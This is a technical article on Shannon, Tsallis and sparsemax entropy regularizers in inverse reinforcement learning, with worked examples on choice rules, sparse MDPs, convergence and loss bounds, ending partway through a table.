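# Tsallis and other generalized-entropy regularizers in inverse reinforcement learning, and what they assume about demonstrators

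## Why inferring a reward from choices needs a model of the chooser

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from a record of the situations it faced and the choice it made in each one. The result is a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions under which those choices make sense. IRL suits tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to score by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples.

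Any IRL method needs an assumption about how choices follow from rewards, because the same choices can imply different rewards depending on whether the chooser plans perfectly or often slips. The usual assumption comes from Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its outcomes. Under this assumption, the agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Tsallis entropy is a wider family of measures with an adjustable index q, and it approaches Shannon entropy as q goes to 1. When q is above 1, the agent never takes sufficiently poor actions.

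### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Most work on IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, each a stretch of road, and 900,000 actions, each a move onto another stretch at an intersection. The reward was negative and represented time, fuel, stress and whatever else drivers care about.

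A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. A reward received t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total of these discounted rewards after taking a in s and following π from then on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer knows the reward and looks for a policy that maximizes this total. An optimal policy chooses an action with the highest Q in each state, and if several actions tie, it can split probability among them in any proportion.

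IRL infers a reward from a policy or from samples of it, but a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal. For example, if every action in every state earns a constant reward c, every course of action has a discounted return of c/(1 − γ). All actions then tie, and because an optimal policy can break ties in any way, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell (2000) identified this degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their heuristic was to prefer the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

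Constant rewards are the most extreme case of this ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two quite different rewards may both fit everything the demonstrator did. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that a change of scale, such as doubling every reward, never alters the optimal policy, whereas other differences do alter it, perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited.

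An analyst can learn little about a reward by assuming only that the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose, for example, that there is one state with four actions worth 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and −1.0, and nothing follows, so each action's value is its reward. The analyst sees the choices but not the values. If the demonstrator always takes the first action, any four values fit as long as none exceeds the first. If the demonstrator instead takes the four actions 41, 33, 20 and 6 times in a hundred, optimality requires all four to be equally good, so only a constant reward fits.

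Real demonstrators are inconsistent, so the analyst needs a rule that relates how often an action is chosen to its value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such a rule a behavioural model. It analyses these models rather than particular IRL algorithms because the results then hold for every algorithm built on a given model.

### Regularized choice and the softmax policy

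A large class of behavioural models has a common form. The agent picks the probabilities p(a) that maximize

Σ p(a)Q(a) − Ω(p),

where the probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to one. The first term is expected value, and on its own it would put all the probability on the best action. The regularizer Ω is a convex function of the probabilities that works like a cost, and with the usual choices of Ω the cost is highest when one action has all the probability. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, developed the general theory for sequential problems, where earlier work had mostly kept to Shannon entropy and a close relative of it.

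If Ω is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, the maximizing p is unique. The maximum, as a function of the action values Q, is the convex conjugate of Ω, written Ω*(Q). Its gradient is the choice rule, a standard fact that *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization* (2021) relies on. So if the value of one action rises slightly, the maximum rises at a rate equal to the probability of that action.

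Each reward now has a unique optimal policy, so a constant reward can no longer explain every behavior. When all four values are equal, expected value is the same for every p, and the agent just minimizes Ω. With Shannon entropy the minimum is the uniform distribution, so a constant reward fits only someone who picks at random. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason for regularizing. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticizes the textbook example itself, because it wrongly suggests that rewards can't be recovered in any kind of MDP. Different rewards can still produce the same policy, however. Adding 5 to all four values doesn't change the choices, and in sequential problems a whole family of rewards fits the same policy. *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025)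 gives this family in closed form for the Shannon case.

The Shannon regularizer is Ω(p) = λ Σ p(a) log p(a), which is minus λ times the entropy. The number λ, the regularization strength, sets how much spread matters relative to value. To find the best p, attach a multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

Q(a) − λ(log p(a) + 1) − μ = 0.

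Solving for p(a) gives exp(Q(a)/λ) times a factor that is the same for all actions, and the sum condition fixes that factor:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/λ).

This is the softmax policy. The derivation never had to enforce the condition that probabilities stay at or above zero, because the slope of p log p is log p + 1, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. The entropy gained per unit of probability added to an action is therefore unbounded near zero and outweighs any finite shortfall in value, so every action keeps a positive probability.

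For the four actions, the softmax policy gives these probabilities at three regularization strengths:

| Action value | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −1.0 | 0.000000002 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

At λ = 1 these are the frequencies of the untidy demonstrator. The odds between two actions equal exp of the difference in their values divided by λ, so the analyst can recover the differences from the log odds. The second action is worth 0.2 less than the first, the third 0.7 less and the fourth 2.0 less. The overall level of the values stays unknown, and so does their scale unless the analyst fixes λ beforehand, since values twice as large with λ = 2 produce the same choices. These inferences depend on the assumed choice rule. With the same four values at λ = 1, the sparsemax policy, which comes from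 Tsallis entropy at q = 2, takes only the first two actions.

When choices are made in sequence, the value of an earlier choice includes the entropy of later ones. In *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2017) give the recursion for the Shannon case, called a soft MDP. The value of a state is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), a smoothed version of the maximum over actions, and the value of an action is its reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. For the four actions at λ = 1, V is about 1.90, of which 0.68 is expected reward and 1.22 is entropy.

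### Feature matching and causal entropy

Softmax choice entered IRL through a different argument. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) started from Abbeel and Ng's proposal that a learner should match the demonstrator's feature counts. Features are measurable properties of a path. The Pittsburgh taxi data had 22, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner whose expected counts equal the demonstrator's earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to know what the drivers value.

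But many distributions over paths have the same average counts. To choose among them, the 2008 paper used Jaynes's 1957 principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. When each action has only one possible outcome, the result gives each path a probability proportional to exp(θ·f), where f is the path's feature counts and θ is a vector of weights. The weights are the multipliers on the matching constraints, and they act as a reward. The fitting procedure raises a weight when the demonstrators' count for that feature exceeds the model's and lowers it when the count falls short. This also maximizes the likelihood of the recorded paths.

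The data came from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent, and a softmax over the optimal cost of each turn reached 77.3. The gain is modest, and it is limited as evidence about drivers because, for speed, the model was fitted only within a fixed class of reasonably good paths. The model's rule gives every path some probability, but here the poor paths had been excluded beforehand.

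The path model and the turn-by-turn softmax differ because a softmax over optimal costs doesn't account for how many equally good routes follow each road. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The softmax gives each of the two first roads a probability of one half, because their optimal costs are equal, so the two routes that share a road get one quarter each. The recursion for V corrects this by adding log 2 to the value of the shared road, since that road later forks into two equal routes. The softmax at A then gives the shared road a probability of two thirds.

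Forks that the agent does not control need different treatment. The 2008 paper handled chance by assuming that it had only a limited effect on behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced that assumption with a new quantity. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of the agent's choice at each step, given only what the agent knows by then. In the discounted form that Gleave and Toyer use, it is the expected sum of −γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) along the path. The entropy of whole paths would also include the randomness of the world, and maximizing it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. If one action leads to a single certain state and another to either of two states on the toss of a coin, with equal rewards throughout and no discounting, maximizing path entropy puts two thirds on the coin toss. Maximizing causal entropy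 puts a half on it, as it should, because the coin is not the agent's choice. The solution of the causal problem is again a softmax over action values with the recursion above. (The 2010 paper uses the word "softmax" for the smoothed maximum V, and not for the policy.)

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal-entropy method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy attempts at hovering as demonstrations. The controller built from the learned costs hovered better than the demonstrations. A rival method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because no cost function makes such flying optimal.

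### Two readings of a regularizer

The last two derivations reach the same formula from different starting points. One describes an agent who trades value against spread, and the other describes an analyst who knows only some averages and assumes no more than they imply. Maximizing entropy subject to matching constraints, with multipliers θ, is the same problem as maximizing reward plus entropy with reward weights θ, which is probably why the literature so often conflates the two interpretations. Gleave and Toyer introduce the method as a model of a demonstrator who maximizes return plus a bonus for randomizing, and two pages later justify it by the maximum-entropy principle.

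On the descriptive reading, the regularizer is a claim about the demonstrator, and it can be false. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) takes this view when it equates maximum-entropy IRL with treating people as Boltzmann rational, meaning that they choose by softmax. Under softmax with λ = 1, someone who faces the four actions a thousand times should take the worst one about 55 times. If that person never takes it, softmax with those values is wrong. An analyst who did not know the values could fit softmax to this behavior only by lowering the action's estimated value without limit, because softmax gives an action zero probability only when its value is minus infinity.

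On the inferential reading, the 6 per cent reflects the predictor's caution, and the demonstrator need not randomize at all. The 2010 paper tends toward this reading, advising that utilities be read as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". It also proves that the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss among predictors given only the feature averages. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. A rule that assigns zero probability to some actions therefore lacks this guarantee when those actions remain possible. Justifying such a rule requires a different loss, or a reason to believe that the demonstrator really does exclude those actions.

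Anyone who replaces Shannon entropy with another entropy therefore needs to establish what behaviour the new regularizer describes, whether demonstrators behave that way, and which axioms it drops. Softmax satisfies some well-known consistency conditions, including Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. A replacement may have to give up some of these conditions.

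## When a regularizer gives poor actions probability zero

The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed his entropy in 1988 for systems such as turbulent flows, which the standard statistics of Boltzmann and Gibbs describe poorly. Da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, trace its spread from physics into machine learning. For a distribution p over actions, the entropy is

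S_q(p) = k(1 − Σ p(a)^q)/(q − 1),

where q is the entropic index and k is a positive constant that sets the units. The formula has no value at q = 1, but it has a limit there. Near q = 1, p^q is approximately p + (q − 1)p log p, so the numerator is approximately −k(q − 1)Σ p log p. The factor q − 1 cancels and leaves k times the Shannon entropy. At q = 2, Σp² is the probability that two independent draws from p coincide, so the entropy is k times the probability that they differ.

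The Tsallis entropy is concave in p when q is positive, so its negative is convex, as a regularizer must be. When q is negative, the entropy is convex, and maximizing it would no longer favour spreading probability across actions. Everything below therefore assumes q > 0.

### The choice rule

With Ω = −λS_q, the agent picks the probabilities that maximize

Σ p(a)Q(a) + λk(1 − Σ p(a)^q)/(q − 1).

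The softmax derivation could ignore the condition that probabilities stay at or above zero, but here that condition matters. Attach a multiplier μ to the sum of the probabilities, as before, and a multiplier β(a) ≥ 0 to each condition p(a) ≥ 0. The first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) are

Q(a) − λkq p(a)^(q−1)/(q − 1) − μ + β(a) = 0 and β(a)p(a) = 0.

The second equation allows β(a) to be positive only where the probability is zero. Take q > 1, and suppose first that an action has positive probability. Then β(a) = 0, and solving for the probability gives p(a)^(q−1) = (q − 1)(Q(a) − μ)/(λkq), which is possible only if Q(a) exceeds μ. For an action with Q(a) at or below μ, no positive probability satisfies the equation, so p(a) = 0 and β(a) makes up the difference μ − Q(a). Both cases fit in one formula:

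p(a) = [(q − 1)(Q(a) − μ)/(λkq)]₊^(1/(q−1)),

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Raising μ lowers every positive probability, so exactly one value of μ makes the probabilities sum to one. That value is a cutoff, and the agent never takes an action worth μ or less. At q = 2 and k = 1/2 the rule reduces to max(Q(a)/λ − τ, 0) with τ = μ/λ, which is the sparsemax policy.

For q below 1 the same first-order condition holds, but q − 1 is now negative and the solution looks different:

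p(a) = [λkq/((1 − q)(μ − Q(a)))]^(1/(1−q)).

When q is below 1, μ lies above the value of the best action, and every action with a finite Q(a) has positive probability. That probability is inversely proportional to a power of the action's distance below μ. At q = 1/2 the power is 2, so doubling the distance divides the probability by four. Under softmax, if an action's value drops from 10λ below the best action's to 20λ below, its probability relative to the best action's is divided by about 22,000. Tsallis entropy gives a cutoff when q is above 1, exponential tails at q = 1, and tails heavier than softmax when q is below 1.

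Some Tsallis regularizers give every action a positive probability, and some recent IRL theory uses the name "Tsallis" for one of these. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study when a reward learned in one environment still works in another. They define the whole family but reserve the name "Tsallis entropy" for q = 1/2 with k = 1, a common choice in work on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs). The resulting policy is (λ/(μ − Q(a)))², which is positive for every action.

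At λ = 0.1, the q = 1/2 policy takes the four actions worth 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and −1.0 with probabilities 0.88, 0.11, 0.015 and 0.002. Softmax at the same λ gives the two best actions nearly the same probabilities but takes the worst action about a millionth as often. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume "steep regularization", which keeps every action's probability positive, so their results do not cover sparsemax demonstrators.

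Readers who know the index from physics may expect the opposite ranges. Physicists describe many heavy-tailed distributions with the q-exponential, [1 + (1 − q)x]₊^(1/(1−q)), which has a power-law tail for q above 1 and reaches exactly zero for q below 1. The exponent 1/(q − 1) in the choice rule belongs to a q-exponential of index 2 − q, so entropy of index 2 gives a q-exponential of index 0, which is a clipped straight line. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same correspondence to rewrite the entropy in terms of generalized logarithms. Da Costa and Modenesi, however, write the regularized policy as a q-exponential with the same index as the entropy. In physics the entropy and the q-exponential often share an index because the constraint uses averages weighted by p^q, whereas a chooser's expected value is an ordinary average.

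### The slope test

Whether a regularizer can produce zeros depends on its slope where a probability reaches zero. Suppose an agent puts all its probability on the better of two actions and considers moving a small amount ε to the other. Expected value falls by ε times the gap between the actions. With q = 2 and k = 1/2, the entropy term rises by about λε, so the agent benefits from the move only if the gap is less than λ. An agent regularized with Shannon entropy always makes the move, however large the gap, because the slope of Shannon entropy is infinite at zero.

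*A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2019) generalizes this. In its setup, an agent receives a bonus λφ(p(a)) for taking an action a to which it gave probability p(a). The function φ never increases with p and equals zero at p = 1, so the bonus rewards unlikely actions. Averaged over actions, the bonus is λΣf(p(a)), where f(x) = xφ(x) is assumed to be strictly concave. The optimal policy gives probability zero to every action whose value falls below a cutoff that contains the term −λf′(0), where f′(0) is the slope of f at zero. If this slope is infinite, the cutoff is minus infinity and every action keeps a positive probability.

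The policy can give an action probability zero only if the slope is finite. A finite slope guarantees zeros when λ is small enough and the actions are not all equally good. The policy concentrates on the best action as λ goes to zero and approaches the uniform distribution as λ goes to infinity. In a randomly generated MDP with 50 states and ten actions, Li and colleagues found that every regularizer they tried gave all actions positive probability once λ was extremely large.

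Tsallis entropy has a finite slope at zero, k/(q − 1), when q is above 1. When q is between 0 and 1, the slope is infinite, as it is for Shannon entropy. Other functions also give a finite slope, including φ(x) = cos(θx) − cos θ for θ up to π/2. A demonstrator who never takes poor actions is therefore evidence for some regularizer with a finite slope, but not for Tsallis entropy in particular.

Li and colleagues also show that the sum of two finite-slope regularizers has a finite slope, but adding any positive amount of an infinite-slope one gives every action positive probability. For example, when two actions differ in value by 2, sparsemax with λ = 1 never takes the worse one. Adding Shannon entropy with weight 0.1 raises that action's probability to about 0.00005, which a data set of ordinary size could not distinguish from zero.

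Economists study the same maximization under the name perturbed utility. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (Lin, Yin and Liu, 2026) draws the same distinction between finite and infinite slopes and adds another way to exclude zero probabilities. The Shannon regularizer has an infinite slope at zero probability, but its value there is finite. In the paper's Cauchy model, the value itself is infinite, so no agent could choose a zero probability.

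### Computing sparsemax

The rule for q = 2 is easy to compute exactly. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced it for neural networks, where they wanted some labels or words to receive exactly zero weight. Its steps are:

1. Divide each action value by λ and sort the results from largest to smallest, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ z_n.
2. Find the largest i for which 1 + i·z_i > z₁ + … + z_i. The first i actions are the support.
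3. Set τ = (z₁ + … + z_i − 1)/i.
4. Subtract τ from every scaled value and replace negative results by zero.

The condition in step 2 is easier to understand as (z₁ − z_i) + (z₂ − z_i) + … < 1, where the sum runs over the actions better than action i. One can picture a threshold that falls from the top value, with each action above it receiving a probability equal to the action's value minus the threshold. When the threshold reaches z_i, the better actions have received the total on the left. If that total is below 1, some probability remains and action i gets a share.

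For the four actions at λ = 1, the scaled values equal the original values. When the threshold falls to 0.8, the first action has received only 0.2 of the probability, so the second action joins the support. At a threshold of 0.3, the first two actions would receive 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the third and fourth actions stay out. With the first two actions in the support, τ = (1.0 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.

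Multiplying the condition by λ shows when each action enters. An action joins the support once λ exceeds the sum of its shortfalls from all the better actions. The second action joins at λ = 0.2, the third at 1.2 and the fourth at 5.1:

| Action value | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
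| −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

At λ = 10 the policy gives every action positive probability, even though the regularizer's slope at zero is finite. At λ = 0.1 it is deterministic. Sparsemax becomes deterministic at a positive λ, here 0.2, whereas softmax does so only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

Sparsemax also has a geometric reading. Dividing the agent's objective by λ and writing z for Q/λ gives

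Σ p(a)z(a) − ½Σ p(a)² + ½ = −½Σ (p(a) − z(a))² + ½Σ z(a)² + ½.

The last two terms do not depend on p, so maximizing the objective means finding the probability distribution closest to z in Euclidean distance. With three actions, the possible distributions form a triangle. Each corner puts all the probability on one action, and each edge gives one action probability zero. The closest point to a z outside the triangle's plane may lie inside the triangle, but it often lies on an edge or at a corner. Lee and colleagues found that the optimality conditions of their sequential problem match this projection in every state. Computing the projection by sorting takes on the order of n log n steps for n actions, and Martins and Astudillo cite methods that take time proportional to n.

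Like softmax, sparsemax gives equal probabilities to actions with equal values and never gives a better action a lower probability than a worse one. Adding a constant to every value also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Every regularized rule has this last property, because adding a constant c to all values adds c to the objective whatever the probabilities are. The "spherical softmax", a proposed replacement for softmax that Martins and Astudillo mention, lacks it because it makes probabilities proportional to squared values. It therefore cannot come from any regularizer that depends on the probabilities alone.

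### Two actions and other indices

Let g be the value of the first of two actions minus the value of the second. Sparsemax assigns the first action probability ½ + g/(2λ) when g is between −λ and λ, 0 when g is below −λ, and 1 when g is above λ. The probability therefore rises linearly with g between the two limits, whereas under softmax it follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−g/λ)).

For any q above 1 the agent drops the worse of two actions at a gap of

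λkq/(q − 1).

This cutoff follows from the choice rule, because setting the better action's probability to 1 puts μ below that action's value by exactly this amount. The cutoff equals λ for sparsemax and grows without limit as q falls toward 1, where the rule becomes softmax and gives every action a positive probability.

With more actions, a gap of this size still excludes an action, because the best action's probability cannot exceed 1. A smaller gap may also exclude it. In the running example at λ = 1, the third action is worth 0.7 less than the first. If only those two were available, sparsemax would take the third with probability 0.15, but the second action, worth 0.8, raises the threshold enough to exclude it.

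Sparsemax and softmax belong to the entmax family, which natural-language researchers use for neural networks that translate text or decide which words to attend to. Entmax writes the index as α and sets k = 1/q. The product kq is then 1 at every index, and for q above 1 the choice rule simplifies to

p(a) = [(q − 1)(Q(a) − μ)/λ]₊^(1/(q−1)).

This convention gives full Shannon entropy as q approaches 1 and the usual sparsemax at q = 2. Da Costa and Modenesi describe q = 1.5 as a popular middle ground.

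For most values of the index q, μ has no general closed formula. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a first-order approximation of the policy except at q = 1, q = 2 and in the limit of infinite q. The paper attributes some of the poor performance at other values of q to the lack of a closed form.

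For a finite list of actions, a numerical search avoids this approximation. The sum of the probabilities falls as μ rises, so the search can start with an interval that contains the right μ and repeatedly halve it. For q above 1, this interval is easy to find because the best action's probability must lie between 1/n and 1. In the four-action example with q = 1.5, k = 1/q and λ = 1, μ lies between −1 and 0. The search converges to −0.417, which gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.37, 0.13 and 0. At the same λ, sparsemax also gives the third action probability zero.

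### Why equal λ does not mean equal randomness

It would be a mistake to read that last comparison as the effect of q alone. The number λ multiplies a different function at each index, so the same λ can describe very different amounts of randomness. With four actions, the largest possible Shannon bonus is λ log 4, or about 1.39λ. The largest sparsemax bonus is 0.375λ. The next table gives the probability of the worse of two actions at λ = 1 under the entmax convention:

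| Gap in value | q = 1/2 | q = 1 (softmax) | q = 3/2 | q = 2 (sparsemax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ even at small gaps, where no rule has reached its cutoff. Near a gap of zero, sparsemax responds to a change in value twice as strongly as softmax. One way to make the rules comparable is to give them all the same response there, which requires λ = 2^(q−1) if softmax has λ = 1. This is about 0.71 for q = 1/2, 1.41 for q = 3/2 and 2 for sparsemax.

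After this adjustment, the probabilities of the worse action at a gap of 1 are 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, in the order of the columns. In a thousand choices at that gap, softmax predicts that the worse action is chosen about 269 times, and sparsemax predicts 250. The difference of about 19 is not much larger than the standard deviation of such a count, about 14. At a gap of 4, softmax predicts about 18 and sparsemax predicts none. Choices between similar options therefore provide little evidence about q, and estimating it requires data on how often people choose clearly worse options.

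Da Costa and Modenesi note that q and a temperature such as λ both control how peaked a distribution is, and they warn that learning the two together is ill-posed unless one is fixed or an explicit rule links them. This warning is fair when both parameters are fitted to choices among options of similar value, but it is too strong when the demonstrator's action values are known, because the tails of the distribution distinguish different values of q.

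The same problem affects comparisons of performance. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots with different regularizers and reported that Tsallis entropy at q = 2 did steadily better than Shannon entropy at the same λ, but this comparison cannot separate the shape of the regularizer from its strength. Their Atari experiments are fairer in this respect because they show each regularizer at the best of three values of λ. Shannon entropy did worse than the other three regularizers in three of the four games.

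Papers also set the constant k differently, so a reported λ describes a demonstrator only if q and k are reported too. At q = 2, changing k from 1/2 to 1 has the same effect as doubling λ. In the running example at λ = 1, the agent never takes the third action if k = 1/2 and takes it 13 per cent of the time if k = 1. Zhu and colleagues keep k = 1/2 at every index. As q approaches 1, their entropy approaches half the Shannon entropy, not the full Shannon entropy as they state, so their policy approaches a softmax with λ/2 in place of λ. At q = 1.5, their convention puts the two-action cutoff at 1.5λ, while the entmax convention puts it at 2λ.

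## Sparse Markov decision processes

Lee and colleagues, whose 2017 paper appeared in a journal in 2018, extended sparsemax from a single choice to a sequence of choices. They add λW(π) to the expected discounted reward, where

W(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t · ½(1 − π(a_t|s_t))].

They call W the causal sparse Tsallis entropy. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a bonus of ½(1 − π(a|s)), which is zero if the action was certain. Averaged over the actions in a state, this bonus is ½(1 − Σπ(a|s)²), the Tsallis entropy at q = 2 and k = ½. W therefore adds up Tsallis entropies step by step, as causal entropy adds up Shannon entropies. For Tsallis entropy, however, the steps do not sum to the entropy of the whole path, even when transitions are deterministic. An MDP with this objective is called a sparse MDP.

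### The sparse Bellman equation

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. In an ordinary MDP, the value V(s) of an optimal policy is the largest Q(s,a). In a sparse MDP, the optimal policy satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a)V(s′),

V(s) = λ spmax(Q(s,·)/λ),

π(a|s) = max(Q(s,a)/λ − τ(s), 0),

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The last line is the sparsemax policy. The function spmax is a smoothed maximum:

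spmax(z) = ½ Σ (z(a)² − τ²) + ½,

with the sum running over the support. To see where it comes from, write the agent's objective in one state, divided by λ, as Σ p(a)(z(a) − ½p(a)) + ½. In the support p(a) = z(a) − τ, so the bracket equals ½(z(a) + τ), and multiplying it by p(a) gives ½(z(a)² − τ²).

For the four actions worth 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and −1.0 at λ = 1, the support contains only the first two, and τ = 0.4. The state's value is 1.16, of which 0.92 is expected reward and 0.24 is entropy. In the soft MDP, the value was 1.90, mostly entropy.

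The smoothed value λ spmax(z/λ) is never below the largest z, because the agent could put all its probability on the best action. With n actions, it exceeds the largest z by at most λ(n − 1)/(2n), because the expected value cannot exceed the largest z and the entropy term reaches its maximum of λ(n − 1)/(2n) when all actions are equally likely.

The entropy of later choices raises the value of earlier ones, though by less than in a soft MDP. Without discounting, a road that later forks into two equally good roads gains λ/4 in value, compared with λ log 2 (about 0.69λ) in a soft MDP.

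### Why value iteration converges

Value iteration starts from any guess at the state values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it. Here U(x) is the result of one step from a guess x. Lee and colleagues use two properties of U to prove that the guesses converge.

The first property is that U is monotone, meaning that raising the guess in some states never lowers U(x) in any state. This holds because the smoothed maximum rises with each action's value at a rate equal to that action's probability, which is never negative. The second property is that adding a constant c to the guess in every state adds γc to U(x), since every action value rises by γc and the probabilities sum to one.

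Suppose that two guesses x and y differ by at most M in any state, so that x ≤ y + M everywhere. Applying U to both sides gives U(x) ≤ U(y) + γM, and the same argument works with x and y exchanged. Each application of U therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 steps reduce any initial error to less than 1 per cent of its size. Two different sets of values cannot both stay unchanged under U, so the sparse Bellman equation has only one solution.

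The same argument works for regularizers other than q = 2, because it relies only on a smoothed maximum whose slopes are probabilities, and the convex conjugate of any suitable regularizer is one. Geist and colleagues build their theory on this conjugate and use the theory to track how approximation errors propagate through a broad family of algorithms. Methods such as soft Q-learning and Trust Region Policy Optimization, or variants of them, are special cases of their framework. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) starts from the same kind of regularized MDP, with any strongly convex regularizer, to study agents that only partially observe the state.

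### How much reward regularization can cost

An agent that values entropy gives up some reward for it. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy without any entropy term, π* an optimal policy of the original MDP, and π_sp the optimal policy of the sparse MDP. Since π* also collects a bonus that is never negative, the best total of reward and bonus is at least J(π*). Hence

J(π*) ≤ J(π_sp) + λW(π_sp).

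W is largest when the policy is uniform in every state, so with |A| actions the loss J(π*) − J(π_sp) is at most

λ(|A| − 1) / (2|A|(1 − γ)).

The same steps with Shannon entropy give a bound of λ log|A|/(1 − γ) for the soft MDP. At λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 the two bounds are:

| Number of actions | Bound on loss, sparse | Bound on loss, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.75 | 13.9 |
| 25 | 4.80 | 32.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 69.1 |
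| 15,625 | 5.00 | 96.6 |

*Tsallis Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended the Bellman equation, the convergence proofs and the bound on the loss to every q above 0. With k = 1, the loss is at most λ(1 − |A|^(1−q))/((q − 1)(1 − γ)). For q above 1, this bound never exceeds λ/((q − 1)(1 − γ)), however many actions there are. For q below 1, the bound grows as a power of |A|. At q = ½ and 10,000 actions, it is 198λ/(1 − γ), compared with 9.2λ/(1 − γ) for Shannon entropy.

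The slope test gives the same dividing line at q = 1. If the entropy of a distribution is Σf(p(a)), as in Li and colleagues' framework, then n equally likely actions have entropy n·f(1/n), which approaches f′(0) as n grows. So the bound for such a regularizer stays finite as actions are added exactly when the regularizer can assign an action zero probability.

### Does the sparse policy really lose less?

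Lee and colleagues prove a smaller bound on the performance gap for sparse MDPs than for soft ones. This does not establish their conclusion that the gap itself is always smaller, because a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller gap.

The conclusion is correct for a single state with equal λ and the same action values. The gap between the probabilities of any two actions in sparsemax's support is at least as large as under softmax, and actions outside the support get zero probability. Compared with softmax, sparsemax therefore shifts probability toward better actions.

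The conclusion can fail over a sequence of decisions. Suppose road A is worth 0.2 more than road B. A leads to a state with 100 equally good actions, and B leads to a state with one good action and 99 disastrous ones. At λ = 1 without discounting, the soft MDP adds log 100, about 4.6, to the value of A, while the sparse MDP adds 0.495. The softmax agent takes the worse road 0.8 per cent of the time, and the sparsemax agent takes it 15 per cent of the time. The large entropy bonus favours the better road in this example, but in other problems it would favour the worse one.

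A more general objection is that the softmax and sparse methods need not use the same λ. A designer who uses softmax can lower λ as the number of actions grows. Multiplying λ by (|A| − 1)/(2|A| log|A|), which is 0.15 for 25 actions and 0.072 for 1,000, makes the softmax bound equal to the sparse bound.

Lowering λ does have a price, which an example makes visible. Take 1,000 actions, of which one is worth 1.0, one 0.8 and the rest −1.0:

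| Policy | Best action | Second action | The 998 poor actions together |
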